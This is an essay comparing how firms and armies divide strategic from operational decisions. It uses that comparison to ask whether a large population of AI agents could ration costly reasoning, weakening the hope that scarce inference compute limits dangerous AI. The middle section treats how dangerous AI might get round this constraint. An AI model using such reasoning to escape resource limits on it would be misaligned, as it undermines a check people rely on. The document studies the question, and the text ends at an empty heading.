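# Strategic versus operational decisions in firms and military commands, and what failures of delegation suggest about AI short of compute

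## How organizations divide large decisions from routine ones, and why this is asked about AI

A strategic decision is a choice of aims, commitments or major resources that is hard to reverse and shapes many later choices. An operational decision is a choice made in carrying out an existing plan. When a manufacturer sells one of its plants, the decision is strategic; when a clerk reorders bolts, it is operational. A high command makes a strategic decision when it commits most of an army to one theater (a region where a war is fought) and holds another thinly. Choosing a supply column's road is an operational decision as business writers use the word, but soldiers use "operational" differently, as explained below.

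Companies and armies tend to reserve strategic decisions for a few senior people and delegate the rest. Delegation here means giving a subordinate the right to decide, not only the work of carrying out a decision. This arrangement has lately become relevant to AI because computing power is limited and careful reasoning uses more of it than quick reasoning. So it matters whether a large number of AI systems could likewise reason carefully about a few things and quickly about everything else.

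### Anthony's levels and Simon's two kinds of decision

The standard division of managerial work comes from Robert Anthony of Harvard Business School. Anthony (1964), in *Framework for Analysis*, argued that "planning and control" covers several different processes, and that companies make expensive mistakes when they treat them as one. Strategic planning means deciding on changes in the organization's objectives, on the resources for attaining them, and on the policies that govern those resources. Examples include buying or disposing of a major plant, adding new product lines, and setting dividend policy. In management control, managers take those choices as given and make sure that the organization obtains and uses its resources effectively and efficiently. The yearly budget is the typical example. The lowest level, which Anthony first called technical control and then, in a 1965 book,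 operational control, means making sure that people carry out specific tasks effectively and efficiently.

Anthony used two examples to draw the lower boundary, between management control and operational control. The stockroom is a case for operational control. If a company knows the demand for an item, the cost of making and storing it, and the loss from an unfilled order, it can calculate the best stock level, and reasonable people will accept the answer. A manager needs to step in only for exceptions. The legal department is a case for management control because no formula gives the right amount of legal service, and two executives who disagree about it have no objective way to settle the dispute.

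Strategic planning, by contrast, involves few people, has no set timetable, and relies on imprecise information from outside the company. Anthony also wrote that the soundness of a strategic plan is "extremely difficult" to appraise. A bad acquisition can look fine for years, much longer than the weeks it takes a bad reorder rule to leave a shelf empty.

Herbert Simon divided decisions differently in a 1960 book on management decisions, and Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, set his distinction beside Anthony's. Simon called a decision programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and somebody has worked out a definite procedure for it, and nonprogrammed to the extent that it is novel, unstructured and consequential, so that the organization has to rely on general intelligence. He meant these as the two ends of a continuum. He also split any decision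 into three phases: noticing that something calls for a decision (which he called "intelligence", borrowing the military term), designing possible responses, and choosing one. In the simple stockroom, all three phases follow rules. When stock falls below the reorder point, a formula gives the quantity and the order goes out.

Gorry and Morton point out that Anthony's scheme sorts decisions by their purpose, while Simon's sorts them by how the manager deals with them. An operational decision can therefore be harder than a strategic one. When a machine breaks down in a way nobody at the plant has ever seen, the problem is operational, but there is no procedure to follow. A board that raises the dividend by the same percentage every year is making a strategic decision almost by rote. An organization that saves its best judgment for strategic decisions will therefore leave some difficult ones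 to people further down. Gorry and Morton also describe an in-between class of decisions, in which the problem is hard to find but fairly easy to solve.

None of these boundaries is sharp, and they move because how much of an organization's work counts as routine depends partly on the techniques it has. Anthony observed that factories had once relied on the foreman's intuition to set production schedules but now used linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best plan within fixed limits.

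### The levels of war, and a word with two meanings

Armies have their own ladder. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022), the service's main manual on how it fights, has four levels. At the national strategic level the government sets policy goals and directs diplomatic, economic, informational and military means toward them. At the theater strategic level a combatant commander, the officer responsible for American forces in a whole region, turns national strategy into a strategy for that region. The operational level is where headquarters plan and conduct campaigns and major operations. Below it, at the tactical level, corps and divisions fight battles that last days or months, and brigades and smaller units fight engagements that may be over in minutes. (The Army released a newer edition in March 2025, as Maxwell (2025) noted in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*.)

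"Operational" thus names the bottom of the business ladder and the middle of the military one. The correspondence is roughly this:

| What people decide | In business, after Anthony | In the U.S. Army |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and major commitments | Strategic planning | National strategic and theater strategic levels |
| How to turn aims into coordinated action | Management control | Operational level of war |
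| How to do the task at hand | Operational control | Tactical level |

The match is loose in the middle row. A campaign plan can commit several divisions for months and be very hard to undo, so many choices at the operational level of war are strategic decisions by the definition at the start of this section. From here on, "operational decision" has its business sense, and "the operational level of war" refers to the military level.

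The military's division of war into levels is fairly recent and not fully settled. The operational level entered American doctrine only in 1982, according to LeFever (2020) in *Levels of Failure*, a paper from the Marine Corps Command and Staff College. The Army introduced it to link tactical actions to military objectives. Officers later expanded the model to cover the whole relation between tactics and national policy, which LeFever argues it does badly. The Army calls the levels "conceptual, without finite limits or boundaries", and some of its commanders work at more than one. For instance, the general in charge of a theater's land forces may help design a campaign and then lead a field army in it.

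### Why senior judgment is scarce

The simplest reason to divide decisions is that a chief executive or a general has limited time. Anthony noted that time managers spend thinking about the future is time they can't spend controlling current operations, and vice versa. Anthony considered balancing the two one of the central problems of management.

Some invented but modest numbers show how little time a chief has for routine decisions. Suppose every superior in a company directs eight subordinates, a number called the span of control, and there are three levels below the chief. The chief then has 8 direct subordinates, 64 people below those and 512 at the bottom. If each of the 512 makes twenty small decisions a day, they make 10,240 in total. A chief who spent ten hours a day reviewing them would have about three and a half seconds for each. Widening the span doesn't help much. With sixteen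 direct subordinates, the company needs fewer levels, but each subordinate gets half as much of the chief's time.

Managers have limited attention as well as limited time. Computer specialists of the 1960s dreamed of a system that would show executives the current state of every activity in the company. Anthony thought companies could build such a system but shouldn't, because managers don't need to know when lot 1007 moved from station 27 to station 28. They need to know whether the process is going to plan and, if not, where the trouble is. Gorry and Morton wrote that people in operational control constantly consult detailed, accurate, internal data, while strategic planners use broad and often external information at irregular intervals and seldom need it to be very exact. They warned that simply adding up the stockroom's records would not necessarily give top managers what they need.

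Somebody has to filter what reaches the chief. A chief protected from detail depends on escalation, which means passing a decision or a warning up to someone with more authority or skill.

Skill at strategic planning is also scarce. Anthony thinks many operating executives are temperamentally not very good at it, and that the pressure of current business would leave them little time for it anyway. Companies responded by setting up separate staffs to gather facts and do the analysis for strategic decisions. This helps senior executives handle more decisions, though someone at the top still has to make the choice.

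### Inference compute and the size of an AI population

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, on a very large body of data. Using the trained model is called inference, and the computing power this takes is called inference compute. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter the model uses. A model that uses 500 billion parameters therefore performs about a trillion operations per token.

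Longer reasoning takes more compute because reasoning consists of tokens too. Before it acts, a modern model writes out intermediate working, such as possibilities, checks and corrections. If an AI agent (a model that pursues a task through a series of steps on its own) writes 200 tokens of working before a step, the step takes about 200 trillion operations. If it writes 20,000 tokens, the step takes a hundred times as many, and in practice somewhat more, because the model must also keep referring back to a longer text.

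The number of agents that can run at once, the AI population, then follows from a division:

$$\text{AI population} = \frac{\text{available inference compute}}{\text{inference compute per agent}}$$

Suppose a developer's chips perform $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second, and each agent writes ten tokens per second, with each token taking a trillion operations. An agent then needs $10^{13}$ operations per second, so the chips can run 300,000 agents. Actual totals may be far larger. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that two years' chip production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running the most capable models.

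If every agent reasons a hundred times as long at every step while working at the same pace, the population falls to 3,000. Forethought's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), on what happens when developers improve performance through inference instead of training, contains the same calculation. A hundredfold rise in inference per task leaves enough compute for one percent as many tasks. GovAI's technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also lists fewer simultaneous copies among the likely effects.

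Inference compute is currently scarce, even though supply is growing fast. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over that year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Sevilla (2026) in *Is a compute crunch coming?*.

But nothing forces every step to get the same amount of reasoning. Let $f$ be the share of steps that get expensive reasoning and $m$ the number of times more that such a step costs. The average cost per step then rises by a factor of $1 + f(m-1)$, and the population shrinks by the same factor. For the 300,000 agents above, with $m = 100$:

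| Share of steps with expensive reasoning | Agents that can run |
|---|---|
| None | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 273,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 151,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 27,500 |
| All | 3,000 |

If one step in a thousand deserves careful thought, providing it barely reduces the number of AI copies a developer can run on its compute, but if one step in ten does, that number falls by nine-tenths.

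### Two inferences from the same comparison

This matters for safety because of the hope that a shortage of compute would limit dangerous AI, meaning AI that pursues harmful ends, whether its own or a user's. If AI is at its most capable only when it reasons at great length, then a shortage would mean that few copies could do so at once. In the version of this hope in Forethought's essay, the first AI systems to match human workers might for a while cost more than the workers do, which would give researchers time to study the systems before they transform anything.

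One reply is that AIs could divide decisions the way firms and armies do. In a company with a hundred thousand employees, perhaps a few dozen people make the considered judgments that direct it, and everyone else follows plans, rules and habits. A population of AIs could likewise reason at length about the few choices that set its course and briefly about the rest. If this inference is right, $f$ in the table is tiny and scarce compute limits dangerous AI only a little.

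The failures of these same organizations support the opposite inference. Decisions that turn out to be momentous can look routine to the person making them, warnings may be held up before they reach senior people, and subordinates have aims of their own. An AI population that used little compute for almost all its reasoning would be vulnerable to the same failures. It could guard against them by reasoning carefully at many more steps, which raises $f$ and shrinks the population, or it could accept the mistakes. Either way, scarce compute would limit it a good deal.

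Forethought's essay offers support for both sides, though it does not argue from firms or armies. In favor of the first inference, users can fit the amount of reasoning to the task, spending a thousand times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on something more intuitive. Someone might even apply a factor of 100,000 to a small number of important tasks, though these would have to be very rare, since applying that factor to one step in 100,000 halves the number of AIs that the same compute can run. On the other side, extra reasoning helps some kinds of task much more than others, and it helps most when solutions can be objectively verified. If Anthony was right about how hard strategic decisions are to appraise, they are nearly the opposite of such tasks. This doesn't settle the matter, because the essay also predicts large gains on tasks that take people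 a long time and reward methodical thinking, and a good deal of strategic planning fits that description.

Which inference is sounder depends on how well delegation works, and there are three main views about that. The first is that senior people should make the few large choices and leave the rest to subordinates. Armies try to do this under mission command, in which a superior states the aim and its purpose and subordinates choose the method. The second is that the center should decide more, because subordinates often lack either knowledge of the wider situation or the incentive to serve the whole organization. The third is that nobody can separate the two kinds of decision in advance, because strategy takes shape while people are carrying it out.

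## The case for stating the aim and leaving the method to subordinates

The fullest version of the first view comes from the nineteenth-century Prussian army. German officers began calling the method *Auftragstaktik* ("mission tactics") only in the 1890s, after decades of practice and argument. Modern armies call their versions mission command.

### From Jena to Moltke

In October 1806 Napoleon's army beat the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt. Case (2014), in *The Exigency for Mission Command*, tells the usual story of what followed. The Prussians noticed that the French moved fast because Napoleon explained his intentions to junior officers, who could then act without detailed orders. So the Prussians gave up set-piece battles and adopted "directive command", in which the commander issued general orders and subordinates decided how to carry them out.

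The history is probably less direct than that. Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, a survey of the German scholarship, treats the reforms after Jena as only a starting point and dates the real beginning to 1858, when Prince William became regent of Prussia and issued an order against superiors who intervene too early. William wrote that such superiors take away their subordinates' joy in the service and stop them from learning independence. Prince Frederick Charles, who commanded a corps, took up the order eagerly. In an essay on the Prussian officer, he described a general telling a staff officer who had calmly carried out an order that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

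Other officers, the "normal-tacticians," wanted binding, standard formations because they feared that an army whose officers each attacked in their own way could not concentrate its fire. The army officially favored independence in its field manual of 1888, but the argument continued for years.

Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, gave this approach its best-known defense in writings that include his 1869 instructions for senior commanders. He thought a staff could plan the mobilization and assembly of an army in detail, but that nobody could rely on a plan past the first clash with the enemy's main force. Each major battle creates a new situation that the next decisions must start from. News and fresh orders travel slowly, while the officer on the spot can already see what has changed. *Commander's Intent*, an essay in a series on the art of command,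 similarly advises officers in war to issue orders as if no messenger carrying a correction will get through.

Moltke also called the advantage of constant personal intervention "largely illusory", in a passage that the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) quotes. He argued that commanders who intervene take over other people's work, make those people less effective, and add to their own tasks until they can't do them all. Like Anthony's objection to showing executives everything, this argument is about attention, so it still applies when communications improve.

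### Königgrätz, July 1866

Prussia's defeat of Austria at Königgrätz on 3 July 1866 is a favorable case for the method. Wilkinson's *The Brain of an Army*, an admiring British account of the Prussian staff written in the 1890s, follows the decisions of the night before almost hour by hour.

On the afternoon of 2 July, William (by now king) and Moltke were at Gitschin in Bohemia. Two Prussian armies lay to the east, a day's march apart, one under Frederick Charles and the other, of about 115,000 men, under the Crown Prince. Headquarters believed that the Austrians were behind the river Elbe, and had arranged for both armies to rest the next day. Then Frederick Charles's officers found at least four Austrian corps on the near side of the river. Frederick Charles concluded that they were about to attack him, and decided to attack first, at daybreak. He issued his orders at nine in the evening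 without asking anyone. Then he wrote to ask the Crown Prince for the help of one or more corps, and sent his chief of staff to tell the king.

The chief of staff reached Gitschin at eleven at night. The king was going to bed and sent him to Moltke, with word that Moltke should come to the king for orders at any hour if the news called for a new decision. Moltke concluded that both armies should attack with all their forces, one from the front and one from the flank. The king agreed at his bedside, and the orders left by midnight.

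The most important of them was Moltke's note to the Crown Prince. Moltke gave a purpose, to support Frederick Charles's army, and an end state, the Crown Prince's army in action against the Austrian right flank. He fixed the resources (all the Crown Prince's forces) and the time (as soon as possible). For boundaries, he listed where the parts of the neighboring army would be at two in the morning, and he canceled that afternoon's orders. He left open the roads, the corps' marching order, and how they should fight when they arrived. The Crown Prince's chief of staff settled the routes at five in the morning, in an order of about twenty lines, and the corps commanders and their staffs arranged the rest.

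When Moltke wrote his note, he wrongly believed that he faced about three Austrian corps and that they would advance. The whole Austro-Saxon army of eight corps was there, defending a strong position. A detailed plan for beating an advance by three corps would have been useless by early morning. But Moltke had chosen an aim that made sense whether he faced part of the Austrian army or all of it, and he had fixed little else. Slow messages were another reason to leave the method to the Crown Prince. The note took four hours to cover about twenty miles, so if he had sent back a question, the answer would have reached him around noon.

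In the morning Frederick Charles could do little more than keep the Austrians busy. The Crown Prince's leading divisions then decided the battle by capturing Chlum, the key to the Austrian position.

Subordinates deserve only part of the credit for this victory. Frederick Charles's initiative brought on the battle, but he had misread the situation. Wilkinson thought the day might have gone badly for Prussia if headquarters had left his arrangements unchanged, because a single extra corps would have made little difference. Headquarters made the decision that won the battle, which was to commit both armies. Moltke let Frederick Charles's attack stand and built on it. He could do that only because Frederick Charles had reported at once, despite having already issued his own orders.

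Moltke also had time to think. Wilkinson counted only five short orders from royal headquarters between 21 June and the battle, and one of those was mostly a reminder to Frederick Charles to hurry. He regarded the decision of 2 July as military common sense, which is very hard to get in a war, however easy it is in a study. He admired the system, which gave one trained officer the movements of the armies as his sole duty.

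The Prussian staff had settled a great deal centrally beforehand. It had planned mobilization in such detail that the government only had to order it. Moving one corps by a single railway took nine to twelve days, so the staff used five lines at once, unloaded the troops along about 250 miles of frontier, and had them march together from there. The staff, not the corps commanders, also made the strategic decision to send 278,000 men against Austria and Saxony and leave only 48,000 for Prussia's other German enemies, because it judged that the smaller states would have to give in if Austria lost.

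Lord Roberts, a British general serving in India, doubted how much all this proved. In a letter that Wilkinson printed, he pointed out that Moltke was an exceptional man whose orders had been good every time, and that the result might have been very different after a setback or with a more capable general among Moltke's subordinates. Evidence from one campaign isn't enough to answer his objection.

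### The principles in current American doctrine

The American manual's 2019 edition seems to be the latest. USAREUR-AF's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft from the Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa, still listed it in March 2026. In it the U.S. Army gives seven principles, each of which guards against a way that delegation can go wrong:

| Principle | What the Army asks for | What it should prevent |
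|---|---|---|
| Competence | Subordinates with the training and experience for the task | Freedom in the hands of people who will use it badly |
| Mutual trust | Commanders who support their subordinates' decisions, and subordinates who expect them to | Waiting for permission, and superiors taking the work back |
| Shared understanding | A common doctrine, vocabulary and view of the situation | Decisions that make sense locally but pull the force apart |
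| Commander's intent | A short statement of the purpose and the desired end state | Units that stop, or carry on pointlessly, once the plan has failed |
| Mission orders | The result to achieve, without the method | Detail that is out of date when it arrives |
| Disciplined initiative | A duty to act, within the intent, when orders no longer fit | Missed opportunities, and subordinates pursuing aims of their own |
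| Risk acceptance | Decisions on incomplete information | Delay in the hope of certainty |

The commander's intent gives subordinates a common aim when they choose their own methods. The Army wants it no longer than a brief paragraph, in the commander's own words, and clear enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. William Slim, the British field marshal who fought the Japanese in Burma, said that the only part of an operation order he wrote himself during the war was the paragraph stating his intention.

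The Army's model is a letter of April 1864 from Ulysses Grant, the Union commander in the American Civil War, to William Sherman. Grant explained that he wanted all the Union armies to work together, and told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and push as far as possible into enemy territory, damaging the South's resources for war. He proposed to "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman replied that he must keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, which Grant's order, as the Army quotes it, did not spell out. Asking for a plan let Grant check that Sherman had understood him while still leaving the method to Sherman.

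This doctrine requires subordinates to take initiative. If there is time, they should tell their commander what has changed and what they propose to do. Otherwise, they should act after considering whether the action serves the commander's intent and whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. If unsure whether to ask first, they should act.

However, the Army recommends more freedom for some tasks than for others. It wants tight control over the flight and landing in an air assault, where many units must arrive in sequence, and much looser control over a pursuit. Commanders must also reserve large decisions for themselves, but the doctrine leaves each commander to judge which ones those are.

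### Judgment spent in advance

Moltke's note could be short because its readers already knew so much. In the system Wilkinson described, a captain trained his company as he saw fit, and his superiors stayed away until they inspected the result. If the company wasn't ready, he was likely to lose his chance of promotion. At the yearly maneuvers, an umpire gave each general a situation and incomplete information, and the general had to decide what to do. Members of the general staff alternated between staff posts and service with the troops, and the army spread them through its larger formations. By the time war came, a superior had watched his subordinates make many decisions and had a fair idea of how they would make the next one.

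Case, who wrote to persuade the U.S. Army to adopt mission command, put even more weight on schooling. German boys could enter a military preparatory school at ten. Before the Second World War, German students fought their map exercises to the end, with surprises and sudden changes of role, while American students usually stopped when the main forces met. So the Americans practiced the part of a battle that a plan covers, but got much less practice at what follows.

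A two-line order takes little effort on the day because senior officers have already spent years selecting, teaching, inspecting and correcting the person who receives it. Counting only the careful decisions made during a campaign would leave out most of that work and overstate how much judgment delegation saves. The U.S. Army deliberately trains people before operations to save time during them, and says commanders should direct people more closely until satisfied with their work. For AI, too, the compute spent on each step is only part of the total if steps that need little compute depend on extensive preparation. The total resources used per step can still become small if the organization uses the same preparation many times.

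The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing*, an essay by the retired Greek general Panagiotis Gkartzonikas, describes a dispute over whether armies can acquire this preparation at all. The historian Robert Citino holds that the method doesn't transfer beyond the society that produced it, while Martin van Creveld and Stephen Bungay think other armies can learn it.

### How far the Germans practiced it

Boff (2018), in *Don't Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command*, argues that above the lowest levels the German army of 1914–1918 had no settled method of command. Moltke the Younger alternated between trying to control everything and leaving his subordinates to themselves, until he lost his post after the failure on the Marne in September 1914. His successor, Erich von Falkenhayn, was insecure in the job and controlled subordinates by withholding resources and bypassing the chain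 of command. Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff did delegate when they took over in August 1916, and Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria later recalled having a free hand on the Somme. After a few months, as the pressure grew, Ludendorff pulled decisions back to headquarters, and eventually he was telling front-line divisions where to put individual anti-tank batteries. Subordinates became afraid to report bad news, so headquarters made decisions with worse information.

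The historian Marco Sigg, whose findings Stahel summarizes, found that the lower tactical levels had less independence in the Second World War than the legend suggests, because radios and commanders who led from the front let superiors direct people closely. A 1944 training document put deviation from orders at 5 percent. Higher up, generals claimed the right to independent action and used it to go well beyond their orders, out of ambition, rivalry and an exaggerated idea of what an attack could achieve. Sigg's three case-study divisions were mostly on the defensive in Russia, so the finding about the lower levels may not hold for faster campaigns. Radio also doesn't necessarily reduce independence. Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026), in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles*, treat the new technologies of 1989–1993 as both inhibiting and helping mission command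 in American forces.

A defender can answer that these are failures to follow the method. Boff's account partly supports this, since he says close control made the army's information and decisions worse. But Ludendorff took authority back as the war got harder, which is when Moltke's reasons for delegating should apply most strongly. If frightened superiors can't resist taking authority back, the method will tend to disappear when an army needs it.

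The American army has had a milder form of the problem. General Stephen Townsend said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", in remarks that Joint Base Langley-Eustis published before the 2019 manual came out. In War Room, the Army War College's online journal, two retired colonels, Doug Orsi and Bobby Mundell, blamed risk aversion and lack of trust. When something goes wrong at a home base, they wrote, the Army tends to add a checklist and make the whole chain of command approve similar matters. They thought commanders found it easier to delegate in the field, partly because it is hard to micromanage units spread over kilometers.

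### The costs of initiative, and of waiting

The German army made this method famous, and its attack in the West in May 1940 offers some of the best evidence of the method's drawbacks. Before the attack, the chief of staff of General Ewald von Kleist's armored force told the division commanders to get across the river Meuse and, according to Case, said "I don't care how you do it". But the force first had to pass through the Ardennes forest on a few roads, to a complicated timetable. Some commanders found their assigned routes too restrictive and neglected march discipline. On the second morning, according to the U.S. Army, Kleist blamed the trouble on the roads on independent decisions by lower-level leaders and threatened offenders with the death penalty. The commanders could choose how to cross the river because their choices there affected mainly their own divisions, but on a shared road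 one column's shortcut delayed everyone behind it.

Relying on officers' initiative also contributed to heavy losses among them. Five weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the 20th Panzer Division reported that it had lost half the officers in its infantry brigades. Stahel cautions that nobody can separate the effect of delegation from that of the German habit of leading from the front. Whatever the cause, an army that relies on its subordinates' trained judgment suffers badly when it loses them.

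Supporters admit these drawbacks but reply that hesitation does more harm. Under the American field regulations of 1941, which the current manual quotes, inaction and neglected opportunities would bring more severe censure than an error of judgment. The Army's favorite illustration is Sicily in July 1943, when high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever was nearby instead of spending hours trying to regroup. The most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure, and some defenders surrendered to much smaller forces. The French army of 1940 is the opposite example. Its "methodical battle" relied on careful planning, control by senior commanders, good communications and an equally deliberate enemy, and the Germans moved too fast for it.

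The Russian general Karl Woide had drawn a similar lesson from Prussia's defeat of France in 1870, which he attributed largely to the initiative of subordinates. He wanted initiative to be a professional duty, but within defined limits, because he thought it could do harm as well as good, and he warned against confusing it with a rage to attack anywhere. Victories are weak evidence for a method of command, though, because they depend on so much else. The Strategy Bridge essay points out that the Red Army beat the Germans without mission command.

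The reply about hesitation is convincing when a chance will be gone in an hour and a mistake would mean losing only one unit. It is much less convincing when a mistake can spread through the whole force, as in the Ardennes. American doctrine allows for this by having subordinates weigh the risk to the wider operation before they depart from orders, but they often can't see enough of the operation to judge that risk.

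## The case for management by exception in firms

Firms arrived at something like the Prussian arrangement, but management writers started with the overloaded superior, not with the officer in the field as army writers did. Their remedy for the overload was management by exception, in which subordinates handle the normal cases and superiors see only the unusual ones.

### Taylor's exception principle

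The American engineer Frederick Taylor called this rule the "exception principle". In *Shop Management*, Taylor (1911) described a manager "fairly swamped at his desk" with letters and reports, who initials every one and believes that this keeps him in close touch with the business. Taylor wanted him to receive only short summaries comparing results with past averages or set standards. An assistant would first go through even these and mark whatever was unusually good or bad. The manager could then take in the state of the business in a few minutes and spend the rest of his time on policy and on studying "the character and fitness of the important men under him".

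This only works if the firm has standards, because otherwise the assistant has nothing to compare the results with.

Taylor wanted a planning department, not the workers, to do as much of the brain work as possible. The department sent the men written instructions and laid out each man's work for the following day. In a 1906 lecture, quoted in *Frederick Winslow Taylor*, a set of course notes from the University of Alberta, he said "We do not want any initiative," whereas American army doctrine requires it. Taylor's example shows that a chief can manage by exception while the people at the bottom decide almost nothing. This saves the chief's attention, but the planners still have to think about every job in the shop.

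### What head office kept at General Motors

General Motors let its subordinates decide much more. William Durant founded the company in 1908 and added about 25 other companies to it. According to *Creating GM's Multidivisional Structure*, a teaching case, these companies kept making their own decisions, doing their own research and producing their own ranges of cars. Alfred Sloan took over this loose collection when he became president in 1923. At Ford, GM's main rival, Henry Ford personally controlled the important decisions.

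Sloan wanted divisions that ran themselves and a central office that could steer them. The business historian Alfred Chandler made the result famous in his 1962 book *Strategy and Structure*. Chandler pointed out in *American Heritage* that no management expert would have recommended such a structure in 1920, because no organization had ever tried it.

In Chandler's account, head office controlled capital and its division among the units, set product policy, and judged the division managers, whom it could promote or replace. Sloan insisted on price guidelines for each line of cars, as *Evolution of Local Dealerships* notes, and these helped keep the divisions from chasing the same buyers. The divisions made the daily decisions about building and selling their own cars and were responsible for making a profit. Freeland, in *The Struggle for Control of the Modern Corporation*, a history of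 General Motors based on its internal papers, explains that this split was meant to leave operating decisions to the people closest to the facts, while giving them less chance to divert the company's resources to their own units.

Head office could leave the divisions alone because it had good accounts. *Management Accounting in an Early Multidivisional Organization* (Johnson, 2012) describes the accounting that gave top and division managers the data to judge individual managers, the whole company and its future policy. These accounts served the same purpose as Taylor's comparative reports, on a much larger scale.

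Chandler called a company organized this way a multidivisional firm, and he thought its head office mattered as much as its divisions. General Motors had divisions from the beginning, but in his view it became well run only when it added a general office with the staff to plan, audit and coordinate. The company is therefore an awkward example of pure delegation, since Sloan took some decisions away from the car companies while leaving them the daily ones.

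### Williamson's explanation

The economist Oliver Williamson, who also studied how superiors lose control as orders pass through layers, tried to explain why the form worked. In the older "unitary" company, the main departments were functions such as manufacturing and sales, so questions involving several of them tended to go to the chief. Williamson argued in *Microanalytic Business History* that in a large company these questions could become too numerous and complex for top management to handle. Meanwhile, department heads sometimes pursued their own departments' goals at the company's expense.

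Williamson thought the multidivisional form eased both problems. He relied on Chandler's explanation that it relieved top executives of routine work and gave them "the time, information, and even psychological commitment for long-term planning". Executives with no department of their own to run were also less likely to argue for one part of the company.

Williamson (1972) added a financial argument in *Antitrust Enforcement and the Modern Corporation*, comparing the multidivisional firm to a miniature capital market. Head office can move the cash that one division earns to whichever division has the best prospects. It also knows more than outside investors do and can look into a single division and correct it early, whereas investors' strongest remedy is to replace the whole management, which is slow and costly. Williamson limited the claim to firms with a strong general office and sensitive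 internal controls.

He also had a more abstract version, which Langlois (2025), in *Business History as Institutional History*, traces to cybernetics, the study of control by feedback. A firm faces frequent disturbances of degree, such as a bad month for sales, and rarer disturbances of kind, such as a new technology. The divisions respond quickly to the frequent ones, and head office responds slowly to the rare ones. This describes the split between operational and strategic decisions well, but it works only if the two kinds of disturbance look different when they arrive. In the mid-1950s, General Motors began losing buyers of economy cars to Volkswagen and other foreign makers. Economy cars brought in a tiny fraction of its profits, so the company reacted slowly to what turned out to be a lasting shift toward smaller cars.

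### What the archives show

Chandler and Williamson both relied heavily on General Motors, but the company's archives don't support the textbook account very well. Freeland found that GM kept strategy strictly separate from operations only briefly before top executives deliberately mixed the two. In 1945 the committee that approved policy, authorized spending and reviewed the divisions' performance included representatives of all five car divisions. Sloan wrote privately that he could not imagine a more scientific way to apply the whole organization's ability to an important problem. Yet in his autobiography, which Chandler had worked on as a research assistant, Sloan treated such arrangements as exceptions to good practice.

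The strict version's main supporter was the chemical company Du Pont, which owned about a quarter of General Motors' voting stock. General Motors finally adopted this version in 1958, after the most profitable decade in its history, and its long decline began afterward. The Chevrolet division's return on investment reportedly fell from 55.4 percent to 10.3 percent between 1964 and 1969. Freeland's explanation is that managers carry out a policy more willingly if they helped make it, and that shutting out the division heads caused conflict.

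The order of events doesn't prove this. General Motors also faced stronger foreign competitors, lawsuits over the safety of its Corvair and, after 1973, an oil shock. Its committees also survived, and Time's *Autos* describes a company in which no major decision could go ahead until committees at division, group and staff level had agreed. But the history removes one of the best pieces of evidence for keeping operating managers out of strategy. It weakens the case for delegating daily operations much less, because the divisions kept running them.

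### Garicano's model of who should know what

Chandler and Williamson gave reasons for reserving some decisions, but no way to calculate how many people one expert can support. Garicano (2000) provided a method in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a survey of the research that followed, presents the model in a simple form.

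Each worker meets one problem per period. She produces one unit of output if she can solve it and nothing if she can't. Some problems are more common than others, but all cost the same to learn. A worker on her own therefore learns the most common problems first and stops when the next one is so rare that the extra output wouldn't cover the cost of learning it. She can then solve a share $F$ of the problems she meets.

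Now suppose she can take the remaining share, $1-F$, to a manager. The manager produces nothing herself and spends a fraction $h$ of her time on each problem that comes up, even when she turns out not to know the answer. With $n$ workers, the questions take up $n \times h \times (1-F)$ of her time. She has one unit of time to give, so the largest number of workers she can serve is

$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-F)}$$

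If $h$ is 0.2, the manager has time for five questions per period. If workers refer 10 percent of their problems to her, 50 workers produce five questions, so she can serve 50. If they refer 20 percent, she can serve only 25.

Garicano derived management by exception from only the cost of learning and the cost of asking. He showed that workers should know how to solve the common problems and managers the rare ones. If a firm did the reverse for some set of problems, it could swap what the two groups know. Output and the total cost of learning would stay the same, but workers would ask fewer questions and managers would have time to spare.

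Some invented numbers show what the firm gains. Suppose that learning to solve 80 percent of problems costs 0.16 units of output, 90 percent costs 0.23, and 99 percent costs 0.46, because the last problems are so rare that a worker must learn a great many of them. With $h$ still at 0.2:

| Arrangement | Problems solved | Net output per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone and learns 90 percent | 90% | 0.67 |
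| Everyone works alone and learns 99 percent | 99% | 0.53 |
| 25 workers learn 80 percent, and one manager learns the next 19 | 99% | 0.79 |

Teaching everybody to expert level is the worst choice here, although it solves as many problems as the hierarchy does, because the firm has to teach the rare knowledge to every worker. With the hierarchy, the firm teaches it once and uses it for 25 people.

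The same arithmetic applies to higher layers of management. If 1,000 workers pass 10 percent of their problems up to managers, they need 20 managers. If those managers solve 90 of the 100 problems they receive, the remaining ten require two senior managers. Each layer is smaller than the one below, as in a real company.

The share of problems passed up to managers corresponds to $f$ in the earlier calculation of AI populations, the share of steps that get compute-heavy reasoning. In Garicano's model, a firm can limit the share passed up only by paying for enough knowledge among its lowest-level workers.

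### Cheaper knowledge, cheaper communication and costly delay

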